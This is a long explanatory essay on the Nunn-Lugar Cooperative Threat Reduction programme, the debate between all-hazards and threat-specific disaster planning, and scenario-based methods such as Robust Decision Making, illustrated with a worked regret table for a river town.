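On 31 July 1991, President George H.W. Bush and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed START, a treaty that limited the Soviet side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The negotiators had assumed that one government would own and count all these weapons. Five months later, the Soviet Union had broken up and the weapons were spread across four countries. Diplomats needed another agreement, the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, to bind all four to the treaty and commit Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to giving up nuclear weapons.

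In April 1991 CIA analysts warned that the Soviet system was breaking down and that hardliners might try to seize power. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later wrote that nobody could have predicted or planned the way events unfolded. That is fair about the timing, but the danger was not a complete surprise. The larger gap was that no US department had the job of helping the Soviets guard their warheads. The Pentagon prepared to fight the Soviet armed forces, and the State Department negotiated with the Soviet government.

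### From a failed coup to a law

On 18 August 1991, hardliners detained Gorbachev at a holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications. The coup collapsed within three days, but until then nobody in Washington could be sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The republics then moved quickly towards independence, and Gorbachev asked the West for help dismantling nuclear weapons.

Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed taking $1 billion from the defence budget, mainly for humanitarian aid. Sam Nunn, his counterpart in the Senate, supported the plan and wanted to spend some of the money on destroying weapons. They had to withdraw the plan in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’* attributes its failure to opposition to any aid for the Soviets during economic trouble at home.

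A Harvard University study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, helped to revive the idea about a week later. It warned that weapons could scatter within or beyond Soviet borders, and that republics willing to give them up might change their minds. Ashton Carter, a physicist who co-wrote the study, presented it to a group of senators over breakfast on 21 November, the day it was released. Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, then proposed a smaller sum for securing and destroying weapons. The Senate approved it on 25 November by 86 votes to 8. Bush signed the law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

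The Soviet arsenal had been just as dangerous when Aspin's plan failed. Nunn and Lugar succeeded partly because they asked for less, and partly because they presented the money as protection for Americans rather than as charity. Humanitarian aid survived in a separate part of the law, which let the Pentagon spend up to $100 million to transport food and medicine. Without a well-timed study and two influential senators, Congress might have done nothing that year.

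### Why Congress could act in three weeks

Contacts organised for other purposes were useful when the Soviet Union collapsed. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* traces the Harvard researchers' study to a task force on nuclear proliferation that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations were already funding. Nunn and Lugar had been attending meetings of a Carnegie group on the same subject. American and Soviet scientists also knew each other from joint experiments in 1988 on measuring nuclear tests, which the National Academies credit with laying the foundation for later technical cooperation.

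The Nunn-Lugar provisions of Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* also let the president move up to $400 million from the Pentagon's existing budget. Senators therefore did not have to vote for new spending on a former enemy. The law protected any activity the defense secretary considered essential to military readiness, such as training.

Finally, the legal authority was broad. The president could set up the programme "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so older restrictions on aid could not easily block it. The programme covered nuclear, chemical and "other weapons". It could assist the Soviet Union, its republics or "any successor entities", so Congress did not have to guess which countries would exist by the time the help arrived.

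But the law set conditions. The president had to certify that each recipient was committed to six things, including spending substantial resources of its own, avoiding excessive military modernisation and respecting human rights. Officials had to notify Congress 15 days before committing any money.

### A slow start

Congress passed the law much faster than officials put it to use. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed the first framework agreement for projects on 17 June 1992 (Budjeryn, *Sen. Sam Nunn*, 2017). A month later, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reported that a lack of money had not been a problem, but that officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects.

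GAO's later reports show how spending developed. Money is "obligated" when officials commit it, for example by signing a contract, and "disbursed" when they pay it out.

| Date | Total obligated | Total disbursed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | $223 million | about $50 million |
| May 1995 | almost $599 million | $177 million |
| August 1996 | over $1 billion | $571 million |

By June 1994, two and a half years after the law, the Pentagon had paid out only about 5% of the $969 million it planned to spend on its 36 projects. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) gives several reasons. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up $135 million. The Russian parliament delayed a science centre for weapons experts by almost two years. American officials had hoped to give Russia surplus US railcars for moving warheads, but the cars were hard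 to adapt to Russian railways, so engineers spent two years developing equipment to improve Russian cars instead. The law had encouraged officials to use American technology where feasible, which probably made the programme easier to defend in Congress but did not always suit the recipients.

Redirecting existing money had helped the law through Congress, but it added to the programme's delays. Officials had to take each transfer from some other part of the Pentagon's budget. At first they could draw on an internal business fund, but by 1993 that money was no longer available, and they struggled to find other sources. They also had only two years to use the first $400 million of transfer authority, and they missed the deadline for $212 million of it because agreements were late and project requirements kept changing.

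Congress fixed this in November 1993, when its *FY94 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1993) gave the programme its own $400 million. Spending rose sharply afterwards, though partly because more agreements were in place. It probably helped that some of the programme's architects, including Carter and William Perry, had joined the Clinton administration. Perry became defense secretary in 1994.

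By 1994 the programme's managers had still not estimated the total cost of meeting their goals. Executive branch officials told GAO that they would keep requesting $400 million a year because they believed Congress found that amount acceptable. Congress then required a plan covering several years. Checks on the aid were also weak. A September 1995 report in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* series found that the Pentagon had published its account of the aid almost five months after the date on the cover, and that its lists of deliveries were outdated and inaccurate. An emergency programme can reasonably begin without such controls, but this one had been running for more than three years.

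### What the programme removed

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus 81. Kazakhstan sent the last of its warheads to Russia by April 1995, Ukraine by June 1996 and Belarus that November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), an organisation that Nunn co-founded, points out that the three countries had given up more nuclear weapons than Britain, France and China had between them.

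The American contribution was clearest in Ukraine, which had fewer missiles to dismantle than Russia but lacked the facilities to do it. The programme supplied fuel, cranes and vehicles for removing warheads, helped build a plant for making old missiles safe, and hired a contractor to destroy silos. It also provided tanks and a storage site for nearly 4,000 tonnes of liquid rocket fuel. In 1996 GAO concluded that Ukraine probably could not have met its START obligations without this help.

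Kazakhstan's government told American diplomats about a store of highly enriched uranium at a metal plant in the east of the country. In the autumn of 1994, an American team spent several weeks packing about 600 kg of it in an operation called Project Sapphire. Military aircraft flew the uranium to Delaware before it went by road to Tennessee. Most of it was about 90% uranium-235, so by the IAEA's measure the shipment was enough for more than 20 bombs.

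The programme also tried to keep weapons experts from selling their knowledge. The Moscow science centre's early projects supported more than 3,000 scientists for about three years. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the programme, says that it eventually provided civilian work for over 22,000. That count can't show how many of them would otherwise have worked for a foreign weapons programme.

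By 2012 the Pentagon's scorecard for the programme listed about 7,600 deactivated warheads and about 900 destroyed land-based missiles. These reductions were real, but some would have happened without the programme. The programme relied mostly on the recipient countries' statements to link reductions to particular projects, according to its own 1996 draft plan.

### How much credit the programme deserves

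The case that Cooperative Threat Reduction succeeded is weakest for Russia. Russia had been dismantling missiles under arms treaties for decades, and it met its START limit on missiles and bombers before much American aid arrived. In 1994 GAO found that Pentagon officials had overstated Russia's need for help with its treaty obligations. Russia also did not want Americans involved in taking apart its warheads. In 1996 a Russian official told GAO that his country had dismantled more systems in the past year with aid than in all previous years without it, but this is hard to believe, since Russian officials had earlier claimed more than 400 launchers eliminated in four years. More plausibly, the aid relieved particular bottlenecks, such as the storage and transport of 100,000 tonnes of rocket fuel.

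The most urgent task, returning short-range nuclear weapons to Russia, was finished before the programme could do much. In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of theirs. These weapons were in some ways more worrying than long-range missiles because they were smaller, more widely scattered and easier to steal. The Russian military had brought all of them back from the other republics by the time the first American armoured blankets, which protect warheads in transit, arrived. Most of the credit belongs to the Russian military and to the republics that let the weapons go.

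The programme also doesn't fully explain Ukraine's decision to disarm. Moscow still held the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons. In January 1994 it agreed to give them up in exchange for reactor fuel, compensation and security assurances, as well as help with dismantling. The Pentagon thought its offer of aid had an important effect on such decisions but could not measure that effect. The aid probably made a deal easier to reach and much easier to carry out.

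The deal served the United States well by removing missiles that could reach American cities and leaving one nuclear-armed successor state instead of four. Ukraine's benefit is more doubtful, since Russia broke its assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Keeping the weapons might not have protected Ukraine, but many Ukrainians now think the exchange was a bad one.

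The outcome also owed a good deal to luck. The National Security Archive notes that the collapse did not produce a "nuclear Yugoslavia", an apt comparison because Yugoslavia was falling into civil war at the same time. Russia's military chain of command held, and as of 1994 American officials knew of no lost or stolen warhead. If several warheads had disappeared in the first year, the same law and people would probably now be an example of a government that acted too late.

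The United States had time to adapt because the Soviet collapse was a slow emergency. It took two and a half years to deliver about $50 million of help, and during that time the danger remained mostly a possibility. By contrast, the operators at Fukushima Daiichi had about 50 minutes between the earthquake and the largest wave. Even with broad legal authority, a legislature could not have supplied a spare generator in that time.

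### The charge that America was paying for Russian weapons

In the 1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the programme had achieved relatively little and had not fulfilled its central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. Other critics argued that if the United States paid to dismantle old Russian missiles, Russia could spend the money it saved on new ones.

Supporters replied that the programme provided equipment and services rather than cash. This prevents some kinds of theft but doesn't answer the objection, because a free crane also saves money for a government that would otherwise have bought one. The aid frees Russian money only if Russia would have done the work anyway. For example, if the United States does a task on which Russia would have spent $100 million, Russia can spend that money on something else.

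The criticism is therefore somewhat persuasive for missiles, which Russia was already dismantling, but much less so for chemical weapons, because American officials expected Russia to give low priority to the expensive work of destroying them. The sums were also modest. By August 1996 the Pentagon had planned $236 million of dismantlement aid for Russia over five years, a small fraction of one year's Russian military budget. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the whole programme's cost at under $3 billion over seven years, less than the United States was spending each year on missile defence research and development.

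Congress could also withhold money when it doubted Russia's conduct. In 1996 the president could not certify that Russia was meeting its biological weapons obligations, so the Pentagon moved $60 million from destroying Russian chemical weapons to dismantling missiles and bombers in the other three countries. The rule put pressure on Russia, but it also delayed the destruction of nerve agents that the United States wanted eliminated.

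### After Russia withdrew

The programme depended on Russian consent, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes how Russia eventually withdrew it. By 2012 Russia could afford to do much of the work itself, and it disliked giving American contractors access to military sites without getting similar access in the United States. The framework agreement expired in June 2013, and Russia's defence ministry stopped taking part. The two governments kept some civilian nuclear work going under another agreement, but in late 2014, after seizing Crimea, Russia refused further American help in securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

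By then the programme had expanded beyond the former Soviet Union, though slowly. The 1991 law was flexible about methods and recipients but applied only to the Soviet Union and its successors. In 2002 Lugar proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $50 million in other countries. The House resisted, and Congress approved the idea only the following year, for short-term projects. The Pentagon first used the new authority in 2004, to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. Most of the geographic limits were lifted in 2008. Meanwhile, the largest known private seller of nuclear technology had turned out to be the Khan network, which drew on Pakistan's programme rather than the Soviet stocks that had worried Americans.

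The wider authority was useful in Syria. In 2013 the Syrian government agreed to give up its chemical weapons, but the civil war made it too dangerous to destroy them there. The following year, American crews neutralised the most dangerous chemicals aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. This was an adaptation, but it still required Syria's agreement. The Congressional Research Service points out that such programmes cannot work where the host government refuses to cooperate.

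The programme now works mainly on disease, and biological work made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's budget request for it in fiscal 2016. The biological work began with dismantling the Soviet biological weapons complex and grew to include improving laboratory safety and disease surveillance around the world. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says the programme has more than 30 partner countries and has built or renovated more than 100 laboratories and storage facilities. Results are harder to judge than they were for missiles, because nobody can count the outbreaks or thefts that a safer laboratory prevented.

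The programme's budget has been shrinking. Congress authorised about $350 million for fiscal 2025 and provided $282.8 million for fiscal 2026. The *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) requests $221.3 million for 2027, 22% less than in 2026. It cites new strategic priorities and the aim of getting allies to carry more of the burden. The programme still covers nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and in May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved a spending schedule for money that remains available until 2028. After inflation, the 2027 request is worth about a quarter of the $400 million that Congress let the Pentagon redirect in 1991.

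## All-hazards planning compared with threat-specific planning

In an emergency that unfolds faster than the Soviet collapse did, people have to manage with the capabilities they already have. Officials have two main ways to choose those capabilities in advance. In threat-specific planning, they prepare separately for each named threat, such as a flood or an anthrax attack. All-hazards planning instead covers the functions that most emergencies need, such as command, communication and supply. The United States has alternated between the two for more than 70 years.

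### What disasters have in common

The case for all-hazards planning comes largely from sociologists who studied how people behave in disasters. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) drew on about four decades of this research, which had found no significant difference in behaviour between natural and technological disasters. People decide whether to believe a warning in much the same way whether it concerns a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. After either kind of disaster, survivors do most of the first search and rescue, the less seriously injured tend to get treatment first, and responders make poor use of the available hospitals.

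Organisations also face similar problems whatever the cause of an emergency. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at the site of one large fire in 1990, many of which had never worked together. Quarantelli therefore advised officials to plan for coordination among strangers rather than for a single commander. The differences that mattered most to planners were in characteristics such as warning time, speed and duration. Earthquakes and explosions both usually strike without warning, while a chemical explosion may have little in common with a chemical leak that slowly pollutes a river. A single plan also costs less than several, and people worried about different hazards can lobby for it together.

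This is good evidence about sudden disasters that strike one community, but weaker evidence about a pandemic, which lasts for months and reaches everywhere at once. Quarantelli also excluded catastrophes, which need somewhat different planning, and acknowledged that researchers had mostly studied developed countries.

### What nobody can improvise

Some capabilities work against only one threat and take too long to create once it arrives. Smallpox vaccine can protect people in the first few days after exposure, but no government could manufacture it in that time, so it has to be in storage already. Potassium iodide tablets fill the thyroid with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine. People need to take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it, and they do nothing against other radioactive substances.

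Decontamination also takes special equipment and training. After a cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, more than 100 staff at one hospital developed symptoms because patients arrived with the poison still on their clothes. General rules can be harmful in chemical emergencies. Firefighters normally hurry to a fire, but Quarantelli warned that hurrying towards unidentified chemicals could turn a minor accident into a disaster. Although he advocated generic planning, he wanted special provisions for such cases within one overall plan.

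Specialised supplies still depend on general functions. Towns near Fukushima Daiichi had iodine tablets in stock in 2011, but most residents never took any because the instruction did not reach them in time.

### From civil defence to counterterrorism

For most of American history, Congress dealt with disasters one at a time. According to AllGov's *Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, Congress first gave disaster aid in 1803, to a New Hampshire town after a fire, and passed more than 100 separate relief measures over the next century. The Disaster Relief Act of 1950 was the first comprehensive law. Around the same time, the government set up a civil defence programme for nuclear war, with sirens, shelters and school drills. Local officials were more likely to face a flood than a Soviet nuclear attack, and in the 1970s the federal government increasingly let them use civil defence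 resources for both.

In 1979 President Carter merged civil defence and disaster relief into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), partly because state governors were tired of dealing with so many federal offices. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency Publication 1* (2010) describes the agency's mission as covering all hazards, but its priorities have changed over time. In the 1980s FEMA devoted much of its attention to nuclear war. After its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a new director, James Lee Witt, concentrated on natural disasters. FEMA's focus shifted to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2003 the agency became part of the new Department of Homeland Security.

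GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) shows that annual funding for the two largest terrorism grant programmes rose from about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion in 2005. By then, nearly three of every four federal grant dollars for first responders, such as police and fire crews, went to programmes focused on terrorism.

### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

Officials derived a national list of capabilities from the 15 National Planning Scenarios, which date from the same years. Twelve of the scenarios were terrorist attacks, ranging from a nuclear explosion to contaminated food. The others were a major earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials left out events that responders already knew how to handle, including floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster.

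According to GAO, officials then listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require. They picked out about 300 critical ones and grouped these into a draft Target Capabilities List of 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue. The final list, in 2007, had 37.

GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on this list were useful in any kind of disaster, and that five of the other six concerned preventing attacks. This only partly supports the argument by Mengesha and colleagues that the scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism. Officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same in every scenario. One expert broke the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 down into a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control, all of which responders already practised.

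The bias was much clearer in the spending. Of the 39 first responder departments that answered GAO's question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. One official worried about specialised equipment "rotting on the shelf". The federal department replied that its grants could pay for equipment with more than one use. The interviews did not cover a representative sample, but the budget figures suggest the same bias.

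### What the Katrina inquiries blamed

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,300 people. Levees and floodwalls around New Orleans failed, some of them at water levels below their design limits, and most of the city flooded. A major hurricane was one of the 15 National Planning Scenarios, and in July 2004 officials had rehearsed a hurricane flooding New Orleans in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, so the disaster is hard to attribute simply to planning for terrorism.

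The congressional inquiries into the response to Hurricane Katrina mostly blamed leadership and execution. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House report, found that officials from the president down had mainly reacted to events despite early warnings, according to the New York Sun's *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*. In a CNN story reposted by This Modern World, the House investigators say the crisis was "not only predictable, it was predicted". They criticised Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, for never invoking the national plan's provisions for catastrophes, which allowed federal agencies to send help before states asked for it. A Senate inquiry also found that officials had ignored long-standing warnings, made poor decisions and relied on systems that failed. It recommended replacing FEMA, but Congress instead strengthened the agency in 2006 and required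 its head to have experience of emergency management.

Officials already had the right planning scenario, so a better one would not have helped much. The shift toward preparing for terrorism may still have done some harm. Terry Ebbert, who ran homeland security for New Orleans, complained that federal rules restricted how grants could be used to prepare first responders, and called the department's all-hazards focus unsubstantiated.

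Katrina also provides some of the best evidence for all-hazards arrangements. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, states lend each other staff and equipment in any kind of disaster. The House investigators found that states had used it to send unprecedented numbers of people to the Gulf Coast in record time.

### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

The current dispute over FEMA is more about who should prepare for disasters than about which hazards to prepare for. In January 2025, President Trump set up a council to review the agency, and some officials wanted to abolish FEMA. Hersher (2026), in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, reports that David Richardson, who led the agency for part of 2025, now says the administration has dropped that goal.

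The council approved its final report in May 2026, restating the mission of protecting the country from all hazards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*. But it also wanted states to take more responsibility. It proposed raising the amount of damage that justifies federal help with rebuilding, and replacing repayment of actual costs with a lump sum based on the hazard and the affected population (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The council did not discuss the future of federal funding for reducing risks before a disaster.

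In August, Cameron Hamilton became the first permanent head of FEMA in Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). In September he narrowed the definition of emergency management to coordinating emergency services to protect lives and property and keep operations going (quoted in Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The older definition, which Maine gives in *What is Emergency Management?*, included making communities less vulnerable. In October Hamilton told states to build up the money and capabilities to handle most disasters themselves, according to Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026).

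States may prepare more carefully if they expect to pay, but sharing rarely used capabilities is cheaper. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 5% chance each year of needing a specialised rescue team. If every state keeps its own, the country has 50 teams and uses two or three in an average year. If the disasters are independent, a national pool of six teams would be enough in about 99 years out of 100. The pool works less well when one disaster hits many states at once, as a pandemic does. States could run the pool themselves through their compact, but somebody would have to pay for the teams between disasters.

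### Whether prepared countries did better against COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, offered an unusually clear test of whether general preparedness helps. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, based partly on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of any disease. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both later had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

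Early studies suggested that the scores were useless or even misleading. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index and a similar set of WHO scores with reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both correlations are weak, but they mean that countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths.

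Well-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose one country has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 95% of them, while a less prepared country has 1,500 and records half. The official figures are 950 and 750, so the country that did better looks worse. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for the old.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and held national income constant. The table gives its results for the first 300 days after each country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means that a score 10 points higher was associated with fewer deaths.

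| Deaths compared | Ratio for each 10 points on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. The association was stronger in the first 100 days (16% fewer deaths) and strongest for the WHO score on detecting disease (27% fewer). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* also found that detection mattered, as the detection score was the only part of the index that consistently helped predict how many first-wave deaths were missing from the official count.

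The relationship between scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at Britain and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55. Part of the reversal may reflect vaccines, which richer countries got sooner, and part may be chance, since the sample was small.

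Bollyky and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries up to September 2021, using estimates of true infections and adjusting for age. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially each other, had fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

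This is plausible because tracing, isolation and vaccination all need people to cooperate. But trusting countries also differ from others in many other ways, such as having less corruption, so the 40% is probably too high. Trust may still help explain the American result. The index's 2021 edition again ranked the United States first overall but gave it the lowest possible score for public confidence in government.

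Together, the studies suggest that general preparedness against disease helps somewhat, mainly because countries find outbreaks earlier, but that a country with a high score can still do badly. They provide little evidence about all-hazards planning more broadly, because the index covers only biological threats. The index also measured the resources countries had, such as laboratory networks, but not how well they used them.

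### Too general, or all-hazards in name only

An all-hazards plan can be so general that nobody knows what to buy. The draft Target Capabilities List described results rather than quantities. For handing out protective medicine, the aim was to reach everyone affected in time to prevent deaths, which isn't specific enough for a city to order supplies. But if planners imagine an anthrax attack in which a million people need antibiotics within 48 hours, and one site can serve 500 people an hour, they can calculate that they need 42 sites working around the clock. They could use many of the same sites to vaccinate people in a pandemic, so a narrow scenario can produce a fairly general capability.

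Vague goals also make progress hard to measure. In 2009 GAO found that the FEMA office responsible for national preparedness still had no strategic plan. A later GAO review, summarised by HSToday, found that states understood their own strengths and weaknesses fairly well, but that FEMA had not used their reports to work out what the whole country needed or what it would cost the federal government to close the gaps.

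The opposite problem is a plan that is labelled "all-hazards" but covers only one threat. The introduction to the *National Planning Scenarios* calls them "all-hazards", despite their focus on terrorism. Maui's "all-hazard" sirens were in practice tsunami sirens, and British officials assumed that being ready for influenza meant being ready for anything. Such labels do harm because they suggest that somebody has already covered the other hazards. The label is easy to check against the budget and the last few exercises.

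### Which functions carry over

Most functions are partly general, and planners need to know where the general part stops.

| Function | What works for most threats | What depends on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Command and communication | Radios, working relationships, agreements to share staff | Which experts to consult |
| Warning | Sirens, phone alerts, announcers whom people trust | Whether to leave, stay indoors or go uphill |
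| Shelter | Buildings, beds, food, lists of people who need help | Location, and how far apart people must sleep |
| Supply | Warehouses, lorries, places to hand things out | Vaccines, iodine tablets, antidotes |
| Medical care | Staff, beds, ways to decide whom to treat first | Isolation, decontamination, particular drugs |
| Detection | Laboratories, staff who share data | The test or sensor itself |
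| Prevention | Very little | Flood walls, vaccination, police intelligence |

Command and communication carry over best from one kind of emergency to another because they depend more on people than on the physical cause. Prevention carries over worst, since a flood wall does nothing against a fire. Supply is in between. Planners have to choose an item for a particular threat and buy it in advance if people will need it sooner than anyone could make or borrow it and nothing else will do the same job. They can leave most other purchases general, provided they have tested them against more than one kind of emergency.

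## Choosing capabilities across many scenarios

Testing a purchase against several kinds of emergency is hard because a government could buy thousands of things and face almost any number of emergencies. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have described two systematic ways to do it. Capability-based planning began in defence, and Robust Decision Making was designed for policies whose effects last for decades. Planners using either method start with the available options and assess how well each would work in many scenarios, rather than predicting one scenario and preparing for it.

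### From one war to many

For nearly four decades, the Pentagon planned its forces mainly around one or two detailed war scenarios. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND study, calls this a trick that worked during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces built to fight it could also do most other things. The trick stopped working in the 1990s, when planners substituted wars against Iraq and North Korea.

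No single scenario is hard in every way, though many people thought these were worst cases. A very large enemy army, for example, takes time to prepare, so it gives the defenders more warning than a small one. Reactor regulators made the same mistake with the large pipe break. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also blames the use of single scenarios more than it blames planning against threats.

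Davis's alternative has roughly six steps:

1. List plausible emergencies by name, including some that seem unlikely.
2. For each one, list the assumptions that could vary, such as warning time, allies, terrain and the enemy's strategy.
3. Decide what the organisation must be able to achieve and how to measure success. "Halt an invasion within 100 km" is a better goal than "buy 50 aircraft".
4. Devise several options for achieving it.
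5. Test each option under many combinations of the assumptions, and record where it succeeds and where it fails.
6. Choose among the options within a budget.

In Davis's example, the defenders must stop an armoured invasion within 100 km, about the depth of Kuwait, using only aircraft and missiles. Davis varied the attackers' speed, the number of vehicles to destroy, the number and effectiveness of the defending aircraft, and the time it took to overcome the enemy's air defences. If the army advances 35 km a day and its air defences hold off the aircraft for five days, it will have covered 175 km before the first air attack, and extra aircraft can't meet the goal. If the delay is one day, it will have covered only 35 km, and extra aircraft become useful. Planners who considered only a one-day delay might have spent all their money on aircraft.

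### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed Robust Decision Making for problems of deep uncertainty, which they define as those where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or which outcomes are better.

Planners usually make a prediction and then choose the best action for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that they may never agree on what to do because they disagree about the forecast, or they may all accept a forecast that turns out to be false. In Robust Decision Making, analysts instead start with a proposed plan and look for futures in which it would fail.

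The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success and how all these might affect each other. A computer program then combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one plan with one possible future. The analysts pick a plan that seems to do reasonably well in most futures and have the computer search for futures in which it does badly. They use these failures to improve the plan or think of a new one, then search again. Participants can add their own surprises at any point.

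Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include futures that look implausible, because they can easily remove one later but can't use one they left out to find a plan's weaknesses. The process gives decision-makers a plan and a description of the futures in which it would still fail, but doesn't prove that the plan is the best one. Decision-makers have to judge whether they can accept those failures.

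The book demonstrates the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. No fixed policy did well across the whole range of futures. A more robust policy set targets for reducing pollution but let later governments relax them. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe this option as a "safety valve" that keeps emission cuts from becoming too expensive. Because the model was fairly simple, the demonstration is better evidence that analysts can carry out the method than that governments should adopt the policy.

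To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use regret, an idea they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. If planners measure results as losses,

regret = loss under the chosen plan − smallest loss under any available plan in the same scenario

Under the minimax regret rule, a planner works out the largest regret each plan could cause and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities. In another version, analysts divide regret by the best available result, since missing out on $100 matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made $1 million.

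### Three plans for the river town

Suppose the river town's council can afford one of three plans. The specialised plan pays for pumps and flood barriers, the general plan pays for radios, crews and shelters, and the mix pays for some of each. The table gives the town's losses in millions, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | A: flood | B: wildfire | C: chemical leak | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
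| Specialised | 20 (0) | 90 (45) | 95 (45) | 45 |
| General | 40 (20) | 45 (0) | 50 (0) | 20 |
| Mix | 28 (8) | 60 (15) | 64 (14) | 15 |

In a wildfire, for example, the general plan is the best, with losses of 45. The mix would have losses of 60, so its regret is 15. The mix is not the best plan in any scenario, but it is the best choice under minimax regret because its losses are never much higher than those of the best plan.

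A council willing to use probabilities can calculate expected losses instead. Let *p* be the probability that the next emergency is a flood, with a wildfire and a chemical leak equally likely otherwise:

- Specialised: 20*p* + 92.5(1 − *p*) = 92.5 − 72.5*p*
- General: 40*p* + 47.5(1 − *p*) = 47.5 − 7.5*p*
- Mix: 28*p* + 62(1 − *p*) = 62 − 34*p*

The general plan has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 0.55, the mix when *p* is between 0.55 and about 0.79, and the specialised plan when *p* is higher. Specialising is therefore the best choice only when the forecast is both confident and right. If the council correctly believes that a flood is 90% likely, the specialised plan will on average save it about 4 million compared with the mix. But if it is wrong and the three emergencies are equally likely, the specialised plan will on average cost it about 18 million more than the mix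 and 23 million more than the general plan.

But the council doesn't need to know *p* exactly. If one councillor puts the chance of a flood at 60% and another at 75%, both should still vote for the mix. Lempert and colleagues recommend using probabilities this way, late in the analysis, to find out how far the probabilities would have to shift before the choice changed.

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. This warning is reasonable for new diseases or political upheavals, but a town with a long flood record and no forest nearby would waste money if it ignored its forecast.

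### Signposts and Dutch flood planning

A plan that works in many futures usually has to change as people learn which future they are in. Planners therefore choose signposts, which are observations suggesting that the plan may need revising. Unlike a trigger, a signpost leads to a review rather than a fixed action. For instance, the river town's council might agree to reconsider its plan if two summers in a row are unusually dry.

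The Netherlands has used signposts on a national scale. About a quarter of the country is below sea level, its flood defences take decades to build, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In 2011 the government's Delta Programme introduced "adaptive delta management", which has much in common with Robust Decision Making. Officials keep several strategies ready, favour measures they can adjust, and switch strategies when conditions change.

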